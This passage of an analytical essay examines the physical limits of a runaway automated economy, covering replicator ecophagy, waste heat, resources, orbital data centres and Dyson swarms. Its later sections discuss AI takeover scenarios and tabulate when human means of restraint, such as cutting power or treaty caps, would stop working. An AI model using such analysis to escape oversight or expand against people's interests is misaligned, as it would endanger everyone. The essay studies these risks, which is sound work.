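100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg) ≈ 7,600 seconds,

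or a little over two hours. Robots that drifted on the wind from one place would need about a month to cross the world. Released at a million places, they would need 40 minutes.

Heat rules out that speed. Freitas takes the energy released in making a kilogram of robot to be about 100 megajoules, so a mass M that copies itself every τ seconds gives off

P = M × (100 megajoules per kilogram) / τ.

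One tonne of robots copying itself every 100 seconds would give off a gigawatt of heat, about the same as the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor. At 1,000 seconds per copy, it would give off a tenth of that. Faster replication is therefore easier to detect, because the same mass of robots shines more brightly in the infrared. Freitas recommends that satellites watch for such hotspots.

Heat also limits how fast the robots can multiply, because too much would cook the living matter they feed on. Freitas calculated how long the last doubling must take to keep the planet below a given temperature. He ignored the greenhouse effect, so his calculation starts with the Earth at 8 °C.

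| Highest average temperature | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 12 °C | about 20 months |
| 27 °C | about 4 months |
| 47 °C | about 6 weeks |
| 100 °C | about 12 days |

The first row is the source of his best-known estimate, that ecophagy slow enough to add only 4 °C would take about 20 months. That seems too long on his own numbers. He multiplies 100 megajoules per kilogram by the mass of all living matter, but that figure applies to finished robots, and only 23% of that mass would become robot. Correcting this shortens the time to between four and five months, so people would still have a warning, but a much shorter one.

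Robots that consumed living matter very slowly might go unnoticed from space, but plants would grow back. Freitas estimates that the robots would have to consume somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter a year to outpace regrowth.

Sunlight-powered versions weaken his case for early detection, because they add little heat. In one of his scenarios, airborne robots use gases in the air to build copies of themselves until they block the Sun. This would take about two days, and instruments could detect a 1% dimming only three and a half hours before darkness. He hopes dust monitors would find the robots sooner, and proposes clearing them from the air with a planet-wide net carried by other tiny robots. Another version would grow on bare rock and take at least 2.6 years to match the mass of living things on land.

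No one has built anything like these robots, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that machines could not place atoms one by one the way Drexler imagined. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to divide, about ten times as long as Freitas's robot would take to copy itself, and each kind can digest only certain foods. Freitas thought a robot that could eat everything was highly unlikely to arise by accident and would take a long, deliberate effort to build. A very capable AI might make that effort, but the chemistry might still not work. Ecophagy is therefore the most speculative case here, and also the deadliest, because robots that consumed all living things would kill everyone.

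Defence is equally unproven. Freitas and Merkle conclude that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected that a defensive shield would itself be extremely dangerous.

### Water, poisons and oxygen

In Critch's story of automated companies, drinking water is among the things that run out, but Critch gives no quantities. Cooling is one use of water that is easy to estimate. Evaporating a kilogram of water carries away about 2.4 megajoules, so an industry that shed all its heat this way would evaporate 13 cubic kilometres a year for each terawatt. At about 310 TW, it would consume as much fresh water as people now withdraw for all purposes, around 4,000 cubic kilometres a year. At 3,100 TW, it would need the entire flow of the world's rivers.

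Both levels lie well below the heat limit, but machines wouldn't have to use rivers. Removing the salt from seawater takes about half a percent of the energy that the water carries away when it evaporates. A large industry could easily supply that energy, and solar panels shed most of their heat straight into the air. River water doesn't need desalination, though, so machines might still take it from people downstream. The evaporated water would fall again as rain, often somewhere else, so the loss would endanger particular regions but be unlikely to cause extinction.

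The claim about toxic by-products is only an assertion in Petillo's account of substrate-needs convergence, which gives no tonnage or dose. The amount of poison can't be worked out from energy use, because it depends on which processes the industry uses and how much it lets escape. If filters catch 98% of a pollutant, emissions return to their original unfiltered level in fewer than six doublings of output. Local poisoning on a large scale seems quite likely in an industry that grew so fast and didn't need clean air itself, but Petillo's argument doesn't establish that the poison would reach everyone.

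Carbon dioxide is an exception, because the quantities are known. Burning all the coal, oil and gas on Nachtrieb and Smith's list would raise its concentration in the air to about 8,000 parts per million if the oceans and plants absorbed none of it. Many countries limit workers' exposure to 5,000 parts per million over a working day. People could probably survive breathing air at 8,000, but the warming would be catastrophic.

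Oxygen is much harder to use up. Freitas calculated that burning a mass of sugar equal to all living matter would consume 0.5% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A similar calculation suggests that burning all that coal, oil and gas would consume about 4.5%, which would feel like moving to a place 400 metres higher in altitude.

Machines might benefit from deliberately removing oxygen from the air, since it corrodes metal, but Petillo doesn't calculate what that would involve. The machines would need fresh rock that can still absorb oxygen, because rusting steel only takes back the amount its iron gave up when it was smelted from ore. Basalt, a common volcanic rock, is about a tenth ferrous oxide, so it takes about 90 kilograms of basalt to absorb one kilogram of oxygen. Removing all the oxygen would mean crushing a layer of basalt more than 200 metres thick across all the world's land, which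 would destroy the fields and forests long before the air became unbreathable.

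## What would slow or stop the growth first?

Grid connections, power equipment and permits already slow the growth of data centres, and money would probably be the next limit. Fuel and metals would limit growth once the economy had grown severalfold, and heat would do so only after it had grown several hundredfold. People control the early limits, but most of these can slow the industry only while it needs people as suppliers, lenders, customers or workers.

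### Waiting for power

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas called for an audit of the data centres waiting to connect to the state's main grid. Requests to connect had reached an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The grid's operator, ERCOT, paused its first group study of large power users the same day. It also stopped approving the start-up of data centres that use 75 megawatts or more. As of 28 November nobody had publicly lifted this pause, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Abbott ordered a separate halt on state permits on 21 September, which ended on 16 November. His reasons were the reliability and security of the grid, household electricity bills and local water, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026).

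The requests come to about four times the capacity of all the world's data centres, and five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. Much of this is speculative, because developers can ask for power in several places and build in only one. The head of the state's utility commission has said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." In September, ERCOT put only 66 gigawatts of the requests in its top tier, which is a seventh of the total but still more than half of the world's present data-centre capacity.

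Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) finds that the projects going ahead have their own power and a customer. One is a Chevron power plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid. At Abilene, one of the largest sites, six of the eight buildings can together draw 618 megawatts. Doubling the world's data-centre capacity would take nearly 200 more sites drawing that much power.

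Sites with their own power still need equipment. Only a few companies make large gas turbines, and buyers have had to wait several years for them. In 2025, a large transformer, which changes the voltage between a power line and a site, typically took two to four years to arrive. Three companies make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI chips. Suppliers are cautious about adding factories because the boom could end before a new factory pays for itself.

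Data centre builders can outbid other buyers for a while. If they bought a tenth of the world's new transformers, for example, they could double their purchases a little over three times before they were buying every transformer made. After that, their purchases could grow only as fast as transformer production. The supply of turbines, memory and electricians would limit growth in the same way.

Official projections are for much slower growth than the runaway scenario requires. The IEA expects about $4 trillion of investment related to data centres by 2030, but it expects their electricity use only to double in those five years, whereas Binder's automated economy could double in about one year. However, the IEA is projecting an industry that people build, so its forecast is weak evidence of how fast machines could build one.

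### Who would pay for it?

If the $4 trillion is spent at roughly $1 trillion a year, and the equipment lasts five years, each year's purchases must earn at least $200 billion a year to recover their price, plus enough to cover interest, electricity and wages. Investors will fund this only while they expect customers to buy the output. The world invests about $30 trillion a year in everything from houses to railways. If spending on data centres doubled every year, it would reach that total in about five years. For spending to grow beyond that, AI would have to enlarge the rest of the economy too.

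Rising prices would slow growth even earlier. Binder expects that AI able to do human work would set off a rush for machinery and construction workers, and that physical goods would at first become more expensive. Idle factories would restart, and more people might work in factories during the boom. Something similar is happening on a small scale in Abilene, where Kern reports that rents have risen by nearly 50%.

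A company that sells to people can't absorb much of an increase in its costs. If it spends 95 cents for every dollar of sales, a 5-cent increase eliminates its profit. It then has to raise its prices, and some customers will leave.

Scarcity would still slow a machine economy that trades with itself, but a loss of customers would not. In the one-industry example of von Neumann's equation, the industry grows by 50% a year and uses up 45 cents of goods per dollar of output. If scarcity raised that to 50 cents, growth would fall to 45%. The equation has no term for customers, because the output that the industry doesn't use up becomes new capital.

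A commenter on Binder's series of posts asked who would buy a car every other day if the economy doubled every month. Another gave the example of a colonist who builds automated factories on an alien planet, where they can multiply whether or not the local animals want their products. Human owners might also keep building because of an arms race. The first commenter replied that these were special scenarios that ordinary economics doesn't lead to.

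That reply seems right about ordinary consumption. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. Waste heat alone would warm the planet by 6 °C if power use reached 10,000 TW. That is more than a megawatt for each of the world's eight billion people, about 130 times what an average American uses now. It is hard to imagine people wanting that much for themselves.

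Rivalry is a more plausible reason to go so far. Binder compares two equally large countries whose economies could grow 80% a year, compounded continuously. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the output after two years. The second country might then cut consumption to keep up, even though nobody wants the extra goods.

### Metals and oil

Running out of minerals would probably not stop the first few doublings. Binder points out that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost has little effect on growth. In his posts, he goes through the metals one by one and concludes that the extra cost of poorer ores would lower the growth rate from 0.79 a year to about 0.77.

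Copper would probably limit growth before any other major metal. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of it, and nearly all of that is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would take about as much again. Ore now contains about 0.5% copper. For an economy ten times as large, miners would have to use ore with about 0.15% copper, and would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of metal. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium cable that carries the same current is thicker but weighs half as much.

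A commenter on the posts raised the harder case of gold and silver, calculating that extracting today's output of both metals from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. This is plausible, because common rock contains only about 4 parts of gold per billion. Matching today's gold mine output would require crushing some 900 billion tonnes of rock a year, about nine times the total mass of materials that humanity extracts now. The commenter expected people to use less as the price rose, but noted that gold is fairly important in electronics.

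Most gold doesn't go into electronics, however. Technology uses about 300 tonnes a year, while people have about 220,000 tonnes in jewellery, vaults and other stocks. If that use doubled every year, the stock would last about nine years. Gold could therefore become an obstacle near the end of the growth, unless engineers replaced it. Silver would be a problem sooner because industry already uses more than half of the supply, much of it in solar panels.

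The estimates for individual metals stop at an economy ten times today's size. Energy use would have to grow about 500-fold to reach the heat limit, and at that scale even iron ore would run out. Mines now extract 2.5 billion tonnes of iron ore a year, from known resources of more than 800 billion tonnes. At 500 times that rate, 800 billion tonnes would last less than eight months. Iron makes up about 5% of the Earth's crust, so machines could still extract iron from ordinary rock, but they would have to dig up far more land and use more energy for each tonne.

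Oil would run short much sooner. Binder expects growth to exhaust the cheap reserves once the economy is several times its present size. He estimates that building a second economy like today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, out of about 1,500 billion that producers could still recover. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion. The shortage would therefore come after one or two doublings. This might not stop growth, because companies already make liquid fuel from coal and natural gas. Gas could supply an economy eight to ten times as large as today's, and coal a much larger one, though the carbon dioxide would do great damage.

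### The slowest sector to copy itself

Without fossil fuels, electricity would be the hardest part of the industry to expand. The table shows how long each sector's capital would take to produce enough output to replace itself, according to estimates in Binder's posts. The estimates assume full automation with current technology, factories that run around the clock except for necessary downtime, and no offices or other capital that serves only human workers.

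| Sector | Time to produce its own replacement |
|---|---|
| Iron and steel | 18 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days |
| Electricity, with today's mix of fuels | 30 days |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days |
| Electricity, all from solar panels | 1.6 years |

These doubling times apply only if the sector has everything else it needs, so the economy as a whole doubles much more slowly than the fastest sectors. At its fastest, it doubles in about 7 months with fossil fuels and 17 months with solar panels.

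This would delay the growth but not stop it. Binder expects a fossil-free economy with today's production methods to double roughly every two years. Even at that rate, energy use would reach the heat limit in about 18 years instead of nine. Better solar panels would shorten that time. Even free energy would not speed up growth very much, because machine tools and steel would then limit it to one doubling every five or six months.

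### Nine objections to explosive growth

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine reasons why AI might not bring explosive growth and judged how likely each was to prevent it. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30%.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely |
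| Land, energy or capital can't expand fast enough | Unlikely |
| Automation takes too long | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | Unlikely |
| Economic statistics miss the growth | Unlikely |
| Research becomes too difficult | Very unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely |
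| The laws of physics limit production | Very unlikely |

Even if each of the nine objections is unlikely to hold, there may be a good chance that at least one does. If "unlikely" meant a 15% chance and "very unlikely" 5%, and the objections were independent, that chance would be 64%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections overlap, which lowers the combined chance, because AI that could overcome one obstacle could probably overcome others. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can automate nearly everything.

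Two of the objections concern measured economic growth and give no reason to expect less heat. An industry would release the same heat even if statisticians failed to record its output. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a preference for human teachers or musicians could hold down measured output while the number of power plants kept growing.

Incomplete automation would matter more. In their model, if people must still do a fraction f of all tasks and machines can do the rest without limit, output grows by a factor of

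f^((1 − ρ)/ρ),

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage of one kind of work holds back the others. With a pessimistic ρ of −2 and a quarter of tasks left to people, output grows only eightfold, or three doublings. For 500-fold growth, people could do no more than about 1.6% of tasks. Unreliable AI could therefore keep the industry well below the heat limit if companies didn't trust it to work without supervision.

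Erdil and Besiroglu give physical limits little weight because current use is far below them. People use about 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, and built-up land covers 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. (Elsewhere their figures put the energy share at 0.1%, but 0.01% is correct.) They conclude that energy use could grow a thousandfold or more, and built-up land almost a hundredfold, before reaching these limits. At 30% a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 18 years, which is long enough to count as explosive growth.

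Their argument that output could grow very fast for a time is sound, but it gives no reason to think the Earth would stay habitable. A thousandfold increase in energy use would bring it to 20,000 TW, twice the level that would warm the planet by 6 °C. The physical limits are so distant that industry could make the Earth uninhabitable for people before reaching them.

### Heat in economic models

A few economists and engineers have asked when waste heat would end growth. In *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, Hein and Rudelle (2020) assume that the world economy can't grow any further once the planet has warmed by 7 °C. They also assume that greenhouse gases will cause 2 to 5 °C of this warming, which leaves 2 to 5 °C for waste heat. From data for 1960 to 2015, they find that world output rises as energy use to the power of 1.48, so doubling energy use goes with about 2.8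 times the output.

If fusion or another new source supplies unlimited carbon-free energy, their formula limits the economy to 1,784 to 7,003 times its 2017 size. At 2% growth a year, the economy would reach that limit in 378 to 447 years. The larger figure agrees closely with the 500-fold increase in energy use at which waste heat alone causes 6 °C of warming. In the formula, the size of the economy is proportional to energy use raised to the power of 1.48, so an economy 7,003 times as large would use only about 420 times as much energy, or 7,700 TW.

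Energy use per unit of output might not fall in an industry that mostly built more of itself. Part of the historical decline reflects a shift from factories to services, while Binder's fastest-growing economy shifts towards machinery, metal and construction. If energy use rose in step with output, the cap would be about 420 times today's economy, and an economy that doubled every year would reach it in less than nine years.

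Hein and Rudelle find that without a new energy source, the cap is much lower, at 1.3 to 14 times the size of the 2017 economy. They put the limit on solar, wind and other renewable power at 23 to 114 TW because people want most of the land for other things. This limit lasts only as long as people can defend those uses of the land.

Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, are more optimistic. They start from an identity,

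growth in energy use = growth in population + growth in income per person − growth in output per unit of energy.

Between 1965 and 2020, energy use grew by about 2.07% a year: population grew by 1.54% and income per person by 1.73%, while the energy used per unit of income fell by 1.2%. If population stops growing and the other two rates continue, energy use grows by only 0.53% a year, and dangerous heat is 1,500 to 2,000 years away. If income also grows slightly more slowly, energy use may never reach the heat limit. In the paper's fuller model, waste heat either stops growth within a few hundred years or never does, depending on assumptions that all seem plausible.

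A stable human population doesn't avoid the energy limit if the economy can build its own workers. If the number of robots doubled every year and each produced as much as before, the energy used per unit of output would have to halve every year to keep total energy use constant. Abbot and Malani find that a growing population can postpone the limit because more people produce more inventions, and AI researchers might do the same. That could work for a time in computing, but steel and aluminium plants already use too close to the thermodynamic minimum of energy for repeated halving.

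Curtis, of the University of Richmond, and Lugauer let heat damage the economy gradually. In Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, a temperature rise of ΔT causes damage of

D = 1 − 1 / (1 + 0.0045 × ΔT²).

Most of the heat damage reduces output directly, and 5% of it slows the growth of technology. In the long run, output grows only as fast as technology reduces the heat released per unit of output. In the main case, that reduction is 0.4% a year, and the economy loses 19% of its output to heat by 2200 and 98% by 2500. If the reduction is faster than the 1.9% annual growth of technology in general, there is no damage.

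The paper's dates are far too early. Its model warms the planet by 1 to 2 °C by 2100, without any greenhouse gases. Waste heat now causes about a hundredth of a degree of warming, and at the paper's growth rates it would cause only a few hundredths by 2100. The error may come from the model's temperature equation, which has no greenhouse effect. The paper sets the heat per unit of output so that the equation matches today's temperature, so some of the warmth that comes from the atmosphere may count as waste heat. The feedback the paper describes, in which growth slows as the planet warms if heat harms production, doesn't depend on these dates.

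### Would heat slow an economy without people?

Much of that feedback would disappear if machines did all the work, because they don't need food or get ill from heat. Curtis and Lugauer take their damage formula from studies of climate change, in which heat ruins harvests, makes workers ill and slows outdoor labour. Under this formula, output falls by 14% at 6 °C of warming and by 89% at 42 °C.

Warming would also reduce the economy's output in other ways. A solar panel produces roughly 0.4% less electricity for each degree of warming, so 42 °C of warming would reduce its output by about 17%. A steam plant that runs at 600 °C can in theory convert at most 67% of its heat into electricity at today's average temperature, and 62% if the surroundings are 42 °C warmer. Computers would need more cooling, and storms and rising seas would damage ports and coastal factories. Nobody seems to have estimated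 the combined effect on a fully automated economy. But if an economy that had doubled every 12 months lost a fifth of the output from its machines, it would double roughly every 15 months.

Heat would eventually stop the machines too, since no known electronics could survive a runaway greenhouse effect that made the ground glow. Long before that, people would have lost their harvests and then any place cool enough to live. Heat would therefore slow the growth before the machines failed only if the industry still depended on people, or if the people or AI systems in charge chose to stop.

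### Law, treaties and the off switch

Texas stopped grid connections within a day, which shows that a government can act quickly, but the stop was only partial. The permit halt lasted eight weeks and ended before the audit was complete. Within days of ordering the halt, the state sent preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant for data centres, according to a report that Kern cites, although the governor's press secretary said that no permits had been approved.

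Binder thinks regulation will slow an automated economy but is very unlikely to stop it. If one American state bans the robots, builders can move to the next, which collects the profits. If the United States bans them and China doesn't, China will soon have far more industry. Even if both agreed to a ban, they would have to prevent every other country from developing or importing the technology. He adds that if production doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead will produce four times as much, including weapons.

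Erdil and Besiroglu draw a similar conclusion from history. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England banned the export of industrial machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out and the government repealed the bans. They expect limits on AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without preventing it. Large training runs are easy to find now because they need so much hardware. As software improves, the same training takes less computing power, and enforcement would need more and more surveillance.

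These arguments are strong against a ban on the technology, but weaker against a limit on how much of it is built. England failed to stop other countries from acquiring machines, but it never tried to limit how many they built. Nuclear arms control didn't confine the weapons to a few countries, yet the global number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. Habitability depends on the total amount of industry. A treaty that capped each country's energy use or solar farms would still let everyone become much richer, and satellites could check compliance, because nobody can hide energy use of a thousand terawatts.

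A cap on growth would still be hard to keep. If ten equal blocs shared the planet, a bloc that broke the cap would gain all the extra output and suffer about a tenth of the harm. Each bloc would keep to the cap only if it expected the others to punish a breach.

Cutting off electricity requires no treaty, and Texas law already makes large new users accept disconnection in an emergency. Disconnection would work well against runaway software in rented data centres, but less well against a site with its own gas turbines, though somebody could close the pipeline. A solar industry spread over a desert could not be shut off from a single point. Data centres and the industry around them would match the world's present electricity use after about six doublings. By the seventh doubling, the industry would get most of its power from plants built for it, and people could cut that power only if they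 still ran the plants or could seize them.

The supply of parts might be a more lasting weak point. A machine economy that made 99% of its own mass but imported its chips would stop growing soon after chip shipments ended, unless it had a large stockpile.

| Means of restraint | When it stops being available |
|---|---|
| Refusing grid connections | When sites generate their own power, as some already do |
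| Refusing loans or custom | When automated firms can supply one another; without wider economic growth, money runs short after about five doublings |
| National laws and permits | When the industry can move abroad, or the state can't enforce its orders |
| Cutting off power | When machines run and defend their own plants, possibly from about the seventh doubling |
| Withholding chips and parts | When the industry can make all of them itself |
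| A treaty that caps total size | When the industry of one violator outgrows that of all the others together |

The time available to enforce a treaty depends on how fast industry can double. If one of ten equal blocs breaks the cap while the other nine stay the same size, it would match their combined industry after 3.2 doublings. If industry doubles once a year, the others have a little over three years to notice, agree on a response and act. If the whole economy could double every two weeks, close to Binder's limit for a minimal solar grid, they would have about six weeks.

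## Would the growth move into space, or leave room for people?

The growth could move into space, and an AI with a whole solar system to use would lose very little by leaving the Earth habitable, since the Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. But this protects people only if whoever controls the industry stops expanding it on Earth in time. Heat makes the Earth dangerous after nine doublings of present human energy use, while using all of the Sun's output, which Nachtrieb and Smith treat as the next limit after the Earth's own, would take about 44.

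### Data centres in orbit

Companies already want to put computers in orbit, mainly for the power. A satellite that follows the line between day and night is almost always in sunlight, so its panels produce three to five times as much energy as the same panels at a good site on the ground. SpaceX has asked the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to one million data-centre satellites. Other applications are for at least 20,000 satellites each, according to Scientific American's *Should we build data centers in space?*. Google's Project Suncatcher would fly satellites carrying its AI chips in tight clusters, with test launches as early as 2027, according to IBM.

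Even a million satellites would be a small start on moving the growth into space. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts the power of the solar array on SpaceX's Starlink V3 satellite at about 50 kilowatts. A million of these arrays would produce about 0.05 terawatts, slightly less than the average power data centres used in 2025.

The most common objection is cooling. Space has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of the company Rendezvous Robotics, compares the servers to little volcanoes in Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). The radiators would certainly be large, but their size is easy to estimate. At 300 K, or 27 °C, each side of a flat panel radiates

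σT⁴ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 460 W/m².

The two sides of a radiator panel together radiate 920 W/m², so a 1-gigawatt data centre needs about 1.1 km² of panel. Allowing for imperfect paint and heat absorbed from the Sun and the Earth, Forethought gives a net figure of 633 W/m² at 20 °C, which raises the area to 1.6 km². The solar panels for the same data centre would cover about 8 km², roughly five times the area of the radiator, based on Forethought's figures for Starlink arrays that have aged for five years.

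Weight is a more serious problem. Radiators like those on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram, so shedding a gigawatt would take 77,000 tonnes of them, or more than 500 flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket. Forethought thinks carbon-fibre panels could shed 175 watts per kilogram, which would cut this to about 38 flights, but nobody has flown such panels at close to this scale.

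Cost depends mostly on launch prices. The table gives Forethought's estimates for building and running a gigawatt of computing for five years. Chips and other computing hardware account for $25.6 billion in every row.

| Location and assumptions | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, own solar panels and gas | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
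| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

Launching a kilogram costs about $1,500 today. To lower that to $100, SpaceX would have to fly each Starship about ten times, and in early 2026 it had not yet reused the upper stage. The two cheaper orbital rows also assume lighter equipment. Even the cheapest orbital option would save only about a fifth compared with the grid, because the chips cost the same everywhere.

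Satellites are also hard to repair. Forethought assumes that 9% of the chips fail each year and that nobody replaces them, so a satellite loses about 38% of its computing power in five years. Links between satellites are too slow for training the largest models, though fast enough for answering users' questions. Experts who spoke to The Intercept (2026) accept that orbital computing is possible but consider it far more expensive and difficult than computing on the ground, and some doubt there is any point in doing it.

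Forethought doesn't expect a meaningful share of computing to be in orbit before 2030, unless AI transforms the economy first. In its slow scenario, rockets launch about 4 gigawatts of computing during 2031. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are running in orbit by the end of 2030. It thinks most new computing could plausibly go to space during the 2030s. That would depend on regulators as well as engineers, because US approvals now limit Starship to 145 launches a year, enough to carry about half a gigawatt.

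### What would still heat the Earth

A data centre in orbit radiates its heat to space and sends down only data, but the rockets that carry it up heat the air. In Forethought's slow scenario, putting each gigawatt of data centres into orbit takes about 270 launches. Each launch burns up to 4,500 tonnes of propellant, about a fifth of it methane, and releases about 50 terajoules of heat. The launches therefore release about a twelfth as much energy as the satellites use in their five-year life. If a fleet used 10,000 TW and every satellite were replaced after five years, the launches would heat the Earth by only about 850 TW.

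Zhu and Zhu doubt that moving computing to orbit could relieve the planet's heat load, because cooling is poor there and launches take energy. The earlier figures suggest that neither problem is decisive. Air pollution would be a bigger problem, because a 10,000-terawatt fleet would need about 1.5 million launches a day. Forethought warns that soot from launches may start to matter for a fleet of just 100 gigawatts, which is 100,000 times smaller. Satellites also leave aluminium oxide in the upper atmosphere when they burn up, and even the 100-gigawatt fleet would leave 30 to 70 times as much as the large constellations that companies now plan. Growth on the scale of the larger fleet could move into space only if factories there made the satellites from rock already in space.

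Moving the computers into space would also leave most of the industry on Earth. Data centres make up 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so the mines, smelters and machine shops would keep heating the planet.

Solar farms in orbit could beam power down to those factories as microwaves, but this would add heat to the Earth just as fuel does, because the energy comes from sunlight that would have missed the planet. If a receiver on the ground turned 80% of the beam into electricity, each watt of electricity would add 1.25 watts of heat. A nuclear plant adds 3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, so using orbital solar instead would delay the heat limit by less than one and a half doublings.

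Philip Johnston, who runs the orbital computing company Starcloud, gives a commercial reason to use solar power in space rather than send it to Earth. In Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*, he says that most of the energy is lost on the way down, and that much of it would have gone to data centres anyway. He has a financial interest in that conclusion, but using the power in space does keep the heat off the Earth.

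### Which would come first?

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe how a fully automated industry could build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. It would take the planet Mercury apart for material:

1. Machines set up 1 km² of solar panels on Mercury.
2. A tenth of the power throws rock into space, at a cost of about 9 megajoules per kilogram.
3. Half of the rock is suitable for collectors. Turning it into collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years.
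4. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, where it lifts more rock.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of it disappearing in the last four years. The full swarm would have about 4 × 10¹⁶ times the area of the first panels, which takes 55 doublings, or one about every seven months. Growth can be this fast despite the five-year wait because, on their assumptions, each square kilometre of panels lifts enough rock in a year for more than 100 km² of collectors.

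*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* objects that the beamed power would overheat Mercury. If all the Sun's output reached the planet and turned to heat, the planet's surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away, and no known material stays solid much above 4,000 K. Dismantling Mercury would take at least 50 years at 4,000 K and more than 800 years at 2,000 K, which is roughly where its rock and iron melt. The post suggests avoiding this limit by using much thinner collectors or by using asteroids, which have weaker gravity and are spread out.

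This objection is a strong one against the 31-year figure, but it matters less for the Earth, because Mercury would overheat only after about two decades. According to the post's reading of Armstrong and Sandberg's graph, power reaches 6,500 TW, equal to the sunlight that falls on Mercury itself, after about ten years. The table compares this with growth on Earth.

| Industry | Starting point | Time to reach about 10,000 TW |
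|---|---|---|
| All human energy use, doubling yearly | 20 TW | 9 years |
| Data centres, doubling yearly | 0.055 TW | 17.5 years |
| Collectors from Mercury | 1 km² of panels on Mercury | a little over 10 years |
| Orbital data centres, doubling yearly | 0.1 TW, in Forethought's fast scenario for 2030 | 17 years after 2030 |

Industry on Earth would probably reach that point first, because it already exists. The ten years on Mercury begin only once an automated mine and factory are working there without supplies from Earth. No spacecraft has yet made a soft landing on Mercury.

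The builders wouldn't need a vast industry on Earth to send that first factory, however. One square kilometre of the lightest panels that Forethought describes would weigh about 1,200 tonnes, or eight Starship loads to low orbit, although the mining machines and the fuel for the trip would add a lot of weight. The builders could therefore keep the Earth's industry near its present size and do most of the growing elsewhere. But while the swarm was small, every new factory on Earth would still add a useful amount of output, so they would have a reason to keep building here too.

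The finished swarm would also be dangerous because it would lie between the Earth and the Sun. If it doubled every seven months, it would go from blocking 1% of the Earth's sunlight to blocking nearly all of it in about four years. The collectors would re-emit the energy as infrared, which might keep the Earth from freezing, but plants can't grow on infrared. To let sunlight through, the AI would have to leave a gap in the swarm that followed the Earth round its orbit.

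### Would an AI leave the gap?

Yudkowsky argues in a 2024 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, that the size of the Solar System is not enough reason to expect AI systems to leave the Earth alone. He calculates that an AI collecting the Sun's energy would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't give you $77 just because he is rich. By the same reasoning, an AI would leave the gap only if it had a motive to, however little energy it would lose.

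Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that people could pay for their sunlight by trading with the AI. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and trade saves one country an hour of work and the other five hours. But the law applies only while both sides go on existing, and it doesn't guarantee that people would produce more with the land and sunlight they live on than the AI would. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the cost of feeding them.

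A rough calculation supports him. The Earth receives about 22 megawatts of sunlight per person. If solar panels turned a fifth of that into electricity, selling it at three cents a kilowatt-hour would bring in more than $1.1 million per person every year. Electricity would become much cheaper in such an economy, but so would whatever people had to sell.

Measuring the Earth's value by the sunlight it receives also understates its value to an AI that wants material. The Earth contains about half of the matter in the four inner planets, so an AI that had used up Mercury would have a reason to consider using the Earth next.

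Yudkowsky argues that the size of the Solar System doesn't protect people from an AI that is indifferent to them, which is a narrower claim than his title suggests. He thinks such indifference is likely, but that claim needs separate arguments. An AI that cared about people wouldn't need a large Solar System to keep them alive, since everyone's bodies together run on 0.8 TW, at 100 watts a person.

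### How much caring would be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt agrees that an industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AI systems in charge had no reason to prevent it. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he considers a takeover by AI systems that work against their developers' intentions. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay their expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. They would give up less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a very slight wish to keep people alive might be enough.

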